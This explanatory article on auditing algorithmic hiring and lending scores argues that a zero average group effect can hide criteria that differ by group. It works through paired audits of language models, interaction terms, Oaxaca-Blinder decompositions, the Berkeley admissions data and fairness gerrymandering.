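# Why a zero average group effect does not rule out differential treatment in algorithmic scoring

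## What an average bias test measures

Employers and lenders use scoring systems to decide whom to interview, hire or lend to. A scoring system is any model or rule that turns an applicant's attributes into a score or a decision. Regulators and researchers test these systems for bias against demographic groups, and most of their tests measure an average, such as the difference in callback rates between Black and White applicants.

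An average bias test changes only the group signal, such as the name on a résumé, and measures the resulting change in score, averaged over all applicants tested. This average is called the average group effect. It can be zero because the system's scores never depend on group, or because the system holds some members of a group to a stricter standard and others to a more lenient one, and the differences cancel out.

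Employers mostly use scoring systems to screen applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias tests of hiring software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human discretion, according to Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*. Many older tools learn from people's ratings of past applicants, but a large language model can rate applicants without any such record. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) gave a model a job description, a teacher's résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers, and asked it for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. In lending, scoring systems typically use income, debts and payment history to estimate the risk of default, which the lender compares with a cutoff.

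### The raw group gap and the impact ratio

The simplest test needs only the records of everyone who applied. The raw group gap is the plain difference in average score or selection rate between groups, with nothing held constant. The impact ratio turns the same comparison into a fraction:

impact ratio of a group = selection rate of that group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer interviews 50 of 100 White applicants and 38 of 100 Black applicants, the raw group gap is 12 percentage points and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 draws scrutiny. The rule comes from 1978 guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Under the current text, EEOC (2024), a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically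 and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. New York City uses the same arithmetic. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection implemented Local Law 144 through a rule, DCWP (2023), that requires auditors to calculate a selection rate for each race and sex category.

The federal guidelines may not last. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unconstitutional, and the EEOC has submitted a proposal to rescind them for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute behind them would stay in force, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

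A raw gap between groups reflects both how the system treats each group and how strong that group's applicants are. Gaebler and colleagues ran into this problem when they had GPT-3.5 rate 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in Texas. When selection required a score of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected more often than White applicants. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants were selected more often, and with a cutoff of 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but even precise ones would not have shown whether the model treated the groups differently, because the groups may have differed in experience or interview quality. Equal selection rates are just as ambiguous, because a system can penalize a group whose applicants are stronger than average and still select that group at the same rate as others.

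### The group coefficient in a regression

Analysts who have only records of past decisions try to remove differences in qualifications with a regression. For loan applications, a simple version is

score = a + b × (1 if the applicant belongs to group B, otherwise 0) + c × income + d × debt + error

The group coefficient b is the estimated average difference in score between members of group B and other applicants with the same income and debt, with some applicants counting more than others. When the controls sort applicants into bands, b is a weighted average of the gaps within the bands, and the weight per applicant is highest where the groups are evenly mixed. An applicant in a band that is half group B counts about five times as much as one in a band that is 5% group B, and a band that contains only one group gets no weight.

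The estimate depends on the controls. If the lender knew which applicants had a guarantor and the data leave this out, b combines any effect of group with the effect of any difference in guarantors between the groups. The equation also gives income the same coefficient, c, for everyone. If the lender's system gives income more weight in one group than in the other, the equation has no term for that difference, and b can reflect it only as part of an average.

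### The paired audit

In a paired audit, the auditor submits pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, which signals group A in one and group B in the other. S(x, A) and S(x, B) are the scores that an application with attributes x receives under the two names. The audit's result is the average of S(x, B) − S(x, A) over all applications tested. Because x is the same in both scores, differences in qualifications don't affect this average, so it directly estimates the average group effect.

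To resolve the ambiguity of their raw gaps, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each teacher's application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, with names, titles and pronouns to match. Eight language models rated the versions. They scored women moderately higher than men and generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White candidates.

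An average bias test has to compare cases that are identical except for the group they signal. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring cases, a raw difference of −0.32 appeared between Black and White names, but in that part of the experiment the two sets of names were on different applications. With the applications held the same, the effect of the rewording shrank to −0.01.

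A paired audit averages over the applications the auditor chose, which may be few. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, used 12 base profiles in each field. The audit also measures only the effect of the signals the auditor changed, and a name can suggest social class as well as race. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could often infer an applicant's race and sex from materials without names or pronouns, so a system that penalized those subtler cues would pass a test that swapped only the names.

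### Fourteen language models and the meaning of a null gap

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a paired audit large enough to measure small average effects. The audit followed two field experiments on human employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points across 108 Fortune 500 firms.

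Gao and colleagues created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex. They differed only in their first and last names, which were distinctively Black for one candidate and distinctively White for the other. The researchers showed each of 14 models one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone screen. They set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero.

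Their measure is the callback rate for White names minus the callback rate for Black names. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. All 13 later models had gaps below zero:

- between −0.16 and −3.01 points for the five models from 2024;
- between −0.16 and −1.04 for the four from 2025;
- between −0.14 and −1.60 for the four from 2026.

Nine of these gaps differed significantly from zero, all in favor of Black names, though two of the nine would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models at once. The gaps by sex changed similarly across the 13 models with complete data. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favored women, by up to 5.80 points. Only one model represents 2023, so the evidence for the earlier side of this comparison is limited. The later results are firmer because they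 come from eight developers.

For the remaining four models, the 95% confidence interval around the racial gap included zero. GPT-5.4-mini had an estimated gap of −0.14 points, with an interval from −0.48 to +0.21. An average effect of a full point in either direction is therefore very unlikely, but an effect of a fifth of a point is still possible.

The average gap can be null even when the name changes some answers. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs. Only the White-named candidate got the callback in 871 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 904. The gap is the difference between these counts as a share of all pairs, (871 − 904) ÷ 24,024, or −0.14%. McNemar's test, the significance test that Gao and colleagues used, checks whether the two counts are equal, so the result can be null even when both counts are large.

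| Model and release date | Gap in points | Only White-named candidate called back | Only Black-named candidate called back | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, November 2024 | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
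| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |

In three of the four models with a null gap, the answer changed with the name more often than in GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a clear gap in favor of White names. This may be partly because GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of candidates, which limited how often its two answers in a pair could differ.

These changed answers are not yet evidence of different standards, because any change of name might change the answer for a borderline candidate. The audit had no pairs of names that signal the same race and the same sex, which would have shown how often this happens. The average would look the same whether the changes were arbitrary or followed a pattern, with White names at an advantage for some jobs or profiles and Black names for others.

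Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The callback gap in hiring was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. To test their method, they also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method estimated an added effect of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish effects of 0.10 or less from zero. Another of their tests could hardly have shown a preference. When they listed the same profile four times under different names and allowed ties, the models declared a tie every time, but the models also did this when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood.

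### Average effects, conditional effects and criteria

Detecting a pattern behind a null gap requires estimating the group effect separately for different kinds of applicant. A conditional group effect is the effect of the group signal among applicants who share an attribute, such as little experience or a given occupation. The average group effect is the mean of these conditional effects, weighted by how many of the tested applicants have each attribute, so positive and negative effects can nearly cancel. Because the weights depend on the sample, a model whose conditional effects differ may have no average effect among entry-level candidates but have one among senior candidates.

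A group-specific criterion is an attribute that changes the score by a different amount depending on the applicant's group. An example is a break in employment that lowers a woman's score by half a point but doesn't affect a man's. Differential treatment is a broader term for scoring the same attributes differently depending on the applicant's group. It also includes subtracting half a point from every woman's score, although each attribute would then have the same effect in both groups.

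The nearest term in US law to differential treatment is disparate treatment. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that it requires proof of intentional discrimination. A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but selects groups at substantially different rates. A minimum height for every applicant can have a disparate impact on women without any differential treatment. Conversely, a scoring system that applies different criteria to different groups can satisfy the four-fifths rule.

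### Where the average test works well

Few methods measure a uniform penalty better than an average test. If a system takes the same amount off the score of every member of a group, each pair in an audit is evidence of the same effect, and the average recovers it whatever the mix of applicants. The auditor does not have to guess which attribute matters or divide the sample into small parts. Gao and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5-turbo's gap at 2.12 points, give or take about 0.3, from 48,048 one-word answers. An impact ratio is even easier to obtain, since an employer needs only counts of applicants and selections.

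Under the EEOC guidelines, US enforcement agencies do not usually expect an employer to examine the separate components of a selection process if the process as a whole shows no disparate impact. To find group-specific criteria, an auditor must go further and vary a qualification, or at least record it, then compare the group effect among applicants who have it with the effect among those who do not. Gao and colleagues published one race gap per model, with no breakdown by job title, employer or qualification.

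## How opposite differences add up to zero

A scoring system can weigh an attribute differently in two groups and still have an average group effect of exactly zero. The simplest case has one attribute, x, whose contribution to the score follows a straight line:

score = a + b·x + c·G + d·(G·x)

G is 1 for applicants in group B and 0 for applicants in group A. Here b is the weight of the attribute and c is the group coefficient, unlike in the loan regression above. The equation reduces to a + b·x for group A and to (a + c) + (b + d)·x for group B, so one more unit of x adds b points in group A and b + d points in group B. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes the same equation as two regression lines that need not be parallel. The interaction term d is the difference between their slopes. If d is zero, every member of group B gets the same c points added, whatever their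 x; otherwise, x is a group-specific criterion.

Subtracting group A's line from group B's gives the conditional group effect for applicants who share a given x:

conditional group effect at x = c + d·x

Because c and d are the same for everyone, averaging this over all applicants tested only replaces x with its mean:

average group effect = c + d·(mean of x)

The average effect is zero whenever c = −d·(mean of x). For any difference in slopes d, however large, some value of c meets this condition. On a graph, the two lines cross at x = −c/d, and the average effect is zero when they cross at the applicants' mean. Belonging to group B lowers the scores of applicants on one side of the crossing and raises scores on the other. The standard deviation of these effects is the size of d times the standard deviation of x, so the gains and losses grow with the size of d while the average stays at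 zero.

With several attributes, the average group effect is c plus one product for each attribute, so a lower weight on experience can offset a higher weight on education. A system can also pass with a nonzero sum if the sum is too small for the audit to detect.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender's system gives applicants in group A 40 points plus 3 for each year of credit history, and applicants in group B 20 points plus 5 for each year. In the equation above, a = 40, b = 3, c = −20 and d = 2. Each group has three applicants, with histories of 5, 10 and 15 years.

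| Years of credit history | Score in group A | Score in group B | Conditional group effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 45 | −10 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 15 | 85 | 95 | +10 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The raw group gap is zero, and a paired audit of these applications would also give an average effect of zero. A regression without an interaction term would fit the line 30 + 4 × years to both groups, with a group coefficient of zero.

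The lender's decisions can still differ by group. With a cutoff of 50, the lender rejects only one of the six applicants, the member of group B with 5 years of history. With a cutoff of 90, it accepts only one, the member of group B with 15 years. At any cutoff above 55 and no higher than 85, applicants with the same history get the same decision in both groups. The rule amounts to a different minimum history for each group:

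| Cutoff | Years needed in group A | Years needed in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 16.7 | 14 |

An impact ratio at the lender's actual cutoff would reveal some of this. At a cutoff of 50, the lender accepts all three applicants from group A and two of three from group B, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio detects the difference because the rule has only one attribute, so at a given cutoff any difference in the required history runs in the same direction for everyone in group B. If a second attribute favored group B at the same cutoff, the two differences could cancel and leave the selection rates equal.

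The zero also depends on who applies. If the three applicants in each group have histories of 5, 5 and 10 years, the average scores are 60 for group A and 53.3 for group B. If they have histories of 10, 15 and 15 years, the averages are 80 and 86.7. The same rule would look biased against group B at a lender with many young customers, biased toward group B at a lender with older customers, and neutral at a lender whose customers have an average history of 10 years. In an audit with invented applications, the auditor chooses the mean of x, which partly determines the result.

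### What c and d measure

In an equation with an interaction term, the group coefficient c is the group effect at the reference profile, the applicant for whom every variable is zero. Analysts often misread it as the average group effect. In the loan example, c = −20 is the effect for someone with no credit history, but everyone in the pool has some. The average effect across the pool is zero, so an analyst who reported that group B loses 20 points on average would be wrong.

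The value of c changes with the choice of zero. If the analyst measures credit history as years above or below 10, the same rule becomes

score = 70 + 3·(years − 10) + 0·G + 2·G·(years − 10)

Every applicant gets the same score as before, but c is now 0. It would be −10 if x were measured from 5 years and +10 if x were measured from 15. The interaction term is 2 in every version. Centering x at its mean makes c equal to the average group effect, but a c of zero then does not show whether the criteria differ. For categories such as education or occupation, the reference profile is the combination the analyst left out of the list of variables, for example a cashier without a degree. A paper can then report "no group effect" when it has estimated the effect only for cashiers without degrees.

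Many researchers interpret c as a conditional effect when the interaction is statistically significant, but as an average effect when it is not. Lorah (2020) challenges that practice in *Interpretation of main effects in the presence of non-significant interaction effects*. The algebra supports the objection, because as long as the product G·x is in the equation and its estimated coefficient is not exactly zero, c is the effect for applicants with x = 0, even when the interaction is not significant.

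The interaction term is the same wherever zero is set, but it assumes that each group's scores follow a straight line. Suppose a lender gives everyone 5 points per year for the first 10 years of history and 1 point per year after that. If all of group B's applicants have less than 10 years and all of group A's have more, the fitted slopes are 5 and 1. The regression would then show a large difference in criteria even though the lender's rule ignores group. *Quantities of Interest for Interactions* (Serrano-Serrat, 2026) distinguishes comparisons between groups at similar levels of a variable from comparisons at different levels. When the variable's effect is nonlinear, the usual linear interaction model gives biased estimates of both.

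### Zero on average and zero for every applicant

Two different null hypotheses can stand behind the phrase "no effect". Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, traces them to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher. In the notation of the paired audit, with S(x, A) and S(x, B) as an application's scores under the two names, they are:

- Neyman's null: the average of S(x, B) − S(x, A) over all applicants is zero.
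- Fisher's null: S(x, B) = S(x, A) for every applicant.

If Fisher's null is true, Neyman's must be true too. The reverse holds only when the effect is the same for everyone. In the loan example the effects are −10, 0 and +10, so Neyman's null is true and Fisher's is false.

In an experiment on human employers, researchers cannot observe these individual effects, because each employer sees a given résumé under only one name. A scoring system can score both versions. If its output has no random component, a single pair with different scores refutes Fisher's null for those two names. By that standard, the audit by Gao and colleagues refuted Fisher's null for GPT-5.4-mini, despite the model's null average gap. But the model's answers may have changed arbitrarily. Evidence that it judged the groups by different criteria would require effects that vary with an attribute such as credit history.

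A test of Fisher's null can also miss cancellation. Fisher's randomization test shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates a chosen statistic each time, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. Analysts commonly choose the difference in averages, which cancellation keeps near zero. Even without cancellation, this version of the test can be weak. In one of Ding's simulations, 70 of 100 units received a treatment whose effects varied from unit to unit. Across 1,000 random assignments, the tests rejected Neyman's null 70 times and Fisher's null only 8 times, although Fisher's null was false. The analyst can instead choose a statistic that would pick up the loan rule, such as the difference between the groups in the weight of credit history.

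Comparing the spread of scores would also expose that rule, since the standard deviation is 15 points in group A and 25 in group B, but it would not expose every rule. If group A scored 55, 70 and 85 at 5, 10 and 15 years of history and group B scored 85, 70 and 55, the two sets of scores would be identical, even though a longer history would raise scores in group A and lower them in group B. The economist Stephen Jenkins made the same point about wages in a 1994 paper quoted by del Río Otero, Gradín Lago and Cantó Sánchez (2004). He argued that discrimination depends on the distribution of the pay differences between each woman and an otherwise identical man, and that comparing the overall wage distributions of women and men cannot reveal those differences.

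### The unexplained part of an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Labor economists measure wage discrimination with a method that Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published in 1973. It starts with the raw group gap and separates the part due to differences in qualifications from the part due to differences in how employers reward them. For the loan equation, with group A's rule as the standard, the decomposition is

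raw group gap = b·(mean of x in B − mean of x in A) + [c + d·(mean of x in B)]

The first term is the explained part. The bracket is the unexplained part, which researchers often treat as an estimate of discrimination. It has the same form as the average group effect, averaged over the members of group B, so it can also be zero when opposite differences cancel.

Suppose group A's applicants average 12 years of credit history and group B's average 10. The average scores are 76 and 70, a raw gap of −6. The explained part is 3 × (10 − 12) = −6, and the unexplained part is −20 + 2 × 10 = 0. An analyst would attribute the whole gap to group B's shorter histories, even though at 5 years of credit history a member of group B scores 10 points below a member of group A.

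Listing the intercept gap of −20 and the slope contribution of +20 separately would reveal the cancellation, but both numbers, like c, depend on the point from which we measure history. If we measure it from 10 years instead of 0, both become zero. The difference in slopes is 2 points per year in either case.

The unexplained part also depends on whose rule serves as the standard. If group B's rule does, the decomposition becomes

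raw group gap = (b + d)·(mean of x in B − mean of x in A) + [c + d·(mean of x in A)]

The bracket now averages the group effect over group A's applicants. When the two groups' means lie on opposite sides of the crossing point, the two versions of the unexplained part have opposite signs. If group A averages 13 years and group B averages 7, the raw gap is −24. The unexplained part is −20 + 2 × 7 = −6 with A's rule as the standard, which suggests bias against group B, but −20 + 2 × 13 = +6 with B's rule, which suggests bias in favor of group B.

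Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one patient dataset. With linear regression, the explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 subsets, and in 2 of them the reversal was significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer model, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant, so a more flexible model does not remove the problem. In one subset of patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for +2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference group and −0.7 points with men as the reference group, though the −0.7 estimate did not differ significantly from zero.

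Some researchers average the two versions instead of choosing one. In the loan example, −6 and +6 average to zero, so the differences cancel again. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both versions.

Del Río Otero and colleagues object that the unexplained part averages the gaps between what each woman earns and what she would earn under the men's wage equation, so a few women's advantages can offset the other women's losses. Their alternative counts each woman's loss and sets any advantage to zero before averaging. For the three members of group B in the table, this gives (10 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 3.3 points instead of zero.

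In this measure, one person's gain cannot offset another's loss. This rests on an explicit value judgment that one woman's advantage does not compensate another for her loss. The measure also needs accurate estimates of the individual gaps. Because it sets negative gaps to zero, random error in the estimates produces a positive average even when nobody has lost anything.

### Simpson's paradox in the Berkeley admissions data

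Cancellation is easy to confuse with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The standard illustration is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analyzed in 1975. The university admitted about 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women. In the six largest departments alone, the rates were 44.5% and 30.4%. Within those departments the picture was different:

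| Department | Men who applied | Men's admission rate | Women who applied | Women's admission rate | Women's rate minus men's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |

Only the difference in department A, in favor of women, is statistically significant. The aggregate gap arose because men and women applied to different departments. About half of the men applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, while 93% of the women applied to the other four. To remove this imbalance, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weighted each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants, using the same weights for men and women. The weighted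 average admission rates were 39% for men and 43% for women.

At Berkeley, an uneven spread of applicants across departments produced a large aggregate gap, although most differences within departments were small. In the loan example, both groups have the same spread of credit histories, and large differences at 5 and 15 years cancel out, leaving no aggregate gap. Weighting departments the same way for both groups corrects the Berkeley comparison, but equal weights cannot reveal cancellation, because the loan example already has them.

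Simpson's paradox also cannot occur with an average group effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the average is a weighted mean of the subgroup effects, so it must be positive if they all are.

In the reweighted Berkeley figures, department A contributes 4.1 points to the 4-point advantage for women. The differences in the other five departments nearly cancel, because B, D and F add about 1.2 points and C and E subtract about 1.1. Chance could explain those differences, but the five departments' combined average would look the same if they had applied different standards.

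Even within departments, the differences between men's and women's admission rates are raw gaps, because nobody resubmitted an application with only the sex changed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, raises the possibility that engineering departments were unwelcoming to women, so the women who applied anyway were better qualified than the men. If so, a department that admitted men and women at the same rate was holding women to a stricter standard.

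## Why a scoring system's differences can cancel

The average group effect in the loan example was zero only because c, at −20, exactly offset the difference in slopes, d. If c and d were unrelated, such an exact offset would be a coincidence, and a zero average would be good evidence that the lender applies the same criteria to everyone.

The limited precision of audits makes the coincidence only slightly more likely. An audit that detects only average effects of more than 1 point would pass the loan rule with any c between −21 and −19. The better reply to the objection is that c and d often have the same cause. An evaluator who trusts one group's qualifications less will rely more on the group's average, which raises weak applicants' scores and lowers strong applicants' scores. A developer who adjusts a system until two groups have equal averages sets c to whatever value achieves this.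 People who rate applicants may hold one group to a lower standard at the bottom of the scale and a higher standard at the top, and a system can learn that pattern from their ratings.

### Signals of unequal reliability

Employers and lenders cannot observe an applicant's true quality, so they have to estimate it from a signal, such as a test score. The economist Edmund Phelps published a model of this problem in 1972. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model and questioned several of its assumptions.

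In the model, the signal equals true quality plus a random error that averages zero. The best estimate combines the signal with the average quality of the applicant's group:

estimated quality = (1 − r) × group mean + r × signal

Here r is the reliability of the signal, the share of its variation that comes from real differences in quality:

r = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

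The group mean has no effect when the signal is perfect (r = 1), but when the signal is worthless (r = 0), every applicant gets their group's mean.

Suppose quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups, but the reliability r is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The errors then have a standard deviation of 5 points in group A and about 12 in group B.

| Signal | Estimate in group A | Estimate in group B | Conditional group effect |
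|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 42 | +8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 66 | 58 | −8 |

The average gap is zero. Group A's line is 10 + 0.8 × signal and group B's is 30 + 0.4 × signal, so the difference in intercepts, c, is +20, the difference in slopes, d, is −0.4, and c + d × 50 = 0. The average gap is also zero for any other pair of reliabilities, because c is the shared group mean times A's reliability minus B's, and d is B's reliability minus A's. An applicant whose signal equals the group mean gets the same estimate however the evaluator weighs the two, so the lines cross at the shared mean.

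The estimates are right on average for each signal, but not for each level of true quality. Applicants whose true quality is 70 have an average signal of 70, so their average estimate is 66 in group A and 58 in group B. The evaluator therefore underrates these applicants by an average of 4 points in A and 12 in B, and overrates applicants whose true quality is 30 by the same amounts.

A scoring system can end up using this rule without anyone intending it. The formula is also the least-squares regression of quality on the signal, so a model that fits a separate line to each group's outcomes will approximate it. This regression makes each group's average prediction equal to its average outcome. If the groups perform equally well on average, their average scores in the training data will therefore be equal, even if their slopes differ. A system that gives the signal the same weight for everyone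 cannot reproduce this pattern.

Phelps assumed that ability varied more among Black workers than among White workers while test errors were equally large, which makes scores more reliable for Black workers. An employer would then rate a Black applicant with a high score above a White applicant with the same score, and do the opposite at low scores. Aigner and Cain found this assumption unappealing because the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students, and additional schooling raised Black workers' earnings less than White workers' earnings. They therefore assumed that scores were less reliable for Black workers, which reverses who gains and who loses but leaves the average effect at zero.

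Aigner and Cain don't regard the result as economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. It is still differential treatment, since two applicants with the same signal get different scores.

### Where the reliability model stops cancelling

The exact zero depends on equal group means. If group B's mean were 40 instead of 50, its line would be 24 + 0.4 × signal and would cross group A's at a signal of 35. A paired audit of a pool with an average signal of 45 would then give an average group effect of −4.

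Two groups with equal average scores can also have different interview rates when an employer selects only high scorers. Suppose quality and error in the original example follow normal distributions, and the employer interviews everyone with an estimate of 60 or more. Applicants in group A then need a signal of at least 62.5, and applicants in group B need at least 75. The employer interviews about 13% of group A and 6% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.43, even though the average scores are equal. With a cutoff of 50, it would interview half of each group. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme version in which the signal is perfect for White workers and worthless for Black workers. Employers hire only people whose estimated productivity is above the overall average, so they hire half of the White workers and none of the Black workers.

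The differences also no longer cancel if the employer is averse to risk. In the example, the variance remaining after the employer sees the signal is 20 in group A and 60 in group B. If the employer subtracts 0.05 points per unit of variance, group A's scores fall by 1 point and group B's by 3, so the average effect becomes −2.

The crossing had little support in the wage data of the time. Aigner and Cain knew of no data in which White workers with low scores on an indicator of productivity earned less than Black workers with the same scores. They concluded that statistical theories of this kind probably do not explain most labor market discrimination.

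Human employers may also not make the adjustment that produces the crossing. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a large résumé audit, cites evidence that employers do not fully correct for the quality of a signal. Its model therefore assumes that they give a subjective impression the same weight for every group, even when it is less precise for some groups. In the model, groups that employers evaluate less precisely face larger callback gaps in every type of job, with no offsetting advantage for weaker applicants.

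Language models weigh qualifications differently by group. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, asked 29 models to choose between pairs of candidates in 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Among the 20 models further trained to follow instructions, an increase of one standard deviation in general skills raised the log odds of selection by 0.19 for White men without a disability, 0.32 for otherwise similar women and 0.31 for otherwise similar Black men.

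The average effects in this experiment did not cancel. The models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without disabilities. But as in the loan example, the average depends on the pool. Women's advantage averaged 0.12 in log odds and grew by 0.13 with each standard deviation of skill. If these estimates are accurate, the advantage disappears about 0.9 standard deviations below average skill, and an audit of candidates centered there would find almost no gender effect. Part of the growth with skill may come from the mix of occupations, because women's advantage was also larger in better-paid jobs.

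Wang and colleagues compare these patterns to statistical discrimination by human employers, but leave open whether the models' inferences reflect accurate beliefs about the groups. They drew candidates' qualifications from the same distributions for every group, so nothing in the experiment made one group's credentials less reliable. The results show AI scoring systems applying different criteria to different groups. Unequal reliability remains a plausible cause, as it does in lending where one group's credit files are noisier.

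### Parity imposed only on broad groups

A developer can deliberately produce a zero average effect by training a system to have equal selection rates across groups. This training may leave differences within the groups unchanged.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Race and sex each divide a population in half, independently of each other, and a rule accepts only Black men and White women.

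| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants accepted | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants accepted | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All applicants accepted | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In an example of fairness gerrymandering, a rule accepts only Black men and White women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so a test of either trait alone finds no difference. Changing an applicant's race from White to Black raises a man's chance of acceptance from 0 to 100% and lowers a woman's from 100% to 0. In the equation for two groups, where G is 1 for Black applicants and x is 1 for men, the effect of race is c + dx, with c = −1 and d = +2. The mean of x is 0.5, so the average effect is zero. The term refers to political gerrymandering, in which a party draws district boundaries that look fair overall but favor its own candidates.

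No developer would write this rule, but training can produce milder versions of it. Training searches for the most accurate system that meets the constraint, and nothing in that search requires removing a difference that the constraint doesn't cover. More generally, optimizing under a single averaged constraint will almost always produce a rule that meets the requirement exactly on average but violates it in particular subgroups.

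Kearns and colleagues found that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments with methods designed to make classifiers fairer, including reweighting the training data and adjusting the classifier's output. These methods often balanced results for each trait separately but left substantial disparities for combinations of traits. This form of cancellation is the best demonstrated in automated classifiers, although the evidence concerns selection and error rates, not paired audits of job or loan applications.

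### The cost of constraining many subgroups

As a remedy, Kearns and colleagues propose requiring approximate parity across a very large collection of subgroups. An imperfect classifier cannot be fair to every conceivable subgroup, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a subgroup, and its error rate among them is 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the collection to subgroups that a simple rule can define, such as a combination of traits or a weighted sum of traits above some threshold.

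One measure of unfairness to a subgroup multiplies its share of the population by the distance between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. For example, if Black women make up a quarter of the population and have an acceptance rate of 0 when the overall rate is 50%, the unfairness is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying by size keeps tiny subgroups from dominating the result, but it also allows large differences for small ones. A limit of 0.025 permits a difference of 50 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population.

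Checking every subgroup is difficult mainly because there are so many. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 full combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a violation is as hard as the standard learning problem of finding a simple rule that predicts a label better than chance when no rule predicts it perfectly. Here the label is the classifier's decision, and the rule may use only the protected traits. No known method solves this problem efficiently in every case, but ordinary tools such as regression often work well on real data.

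Kearns and colleagues train a classifier by alternating between two algorithms. An "auditor" searches for the subgroup with the largest disparity, and a "learner" then retrains the classifier with a penalty for that disparity. The researchers tested the method on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The auditor looked for differences in the false positive rate, the share of low-crime communities labeled high-crime, across subgroups defined by 18 mostly racial attributes.

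Always predicting low crime would have been wrong about 30% of the time. The most accurate classifier on the trade-off curve was wrong about 12% of the time and had an unfairness of 0.025. Eliminating the unfairness that the auditor could find raised the error to about 21%. The experiment measured error and unfairness on the training data, so the increase in error could differ on new data. The records describe communities, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the error would increase for an employer or lender.

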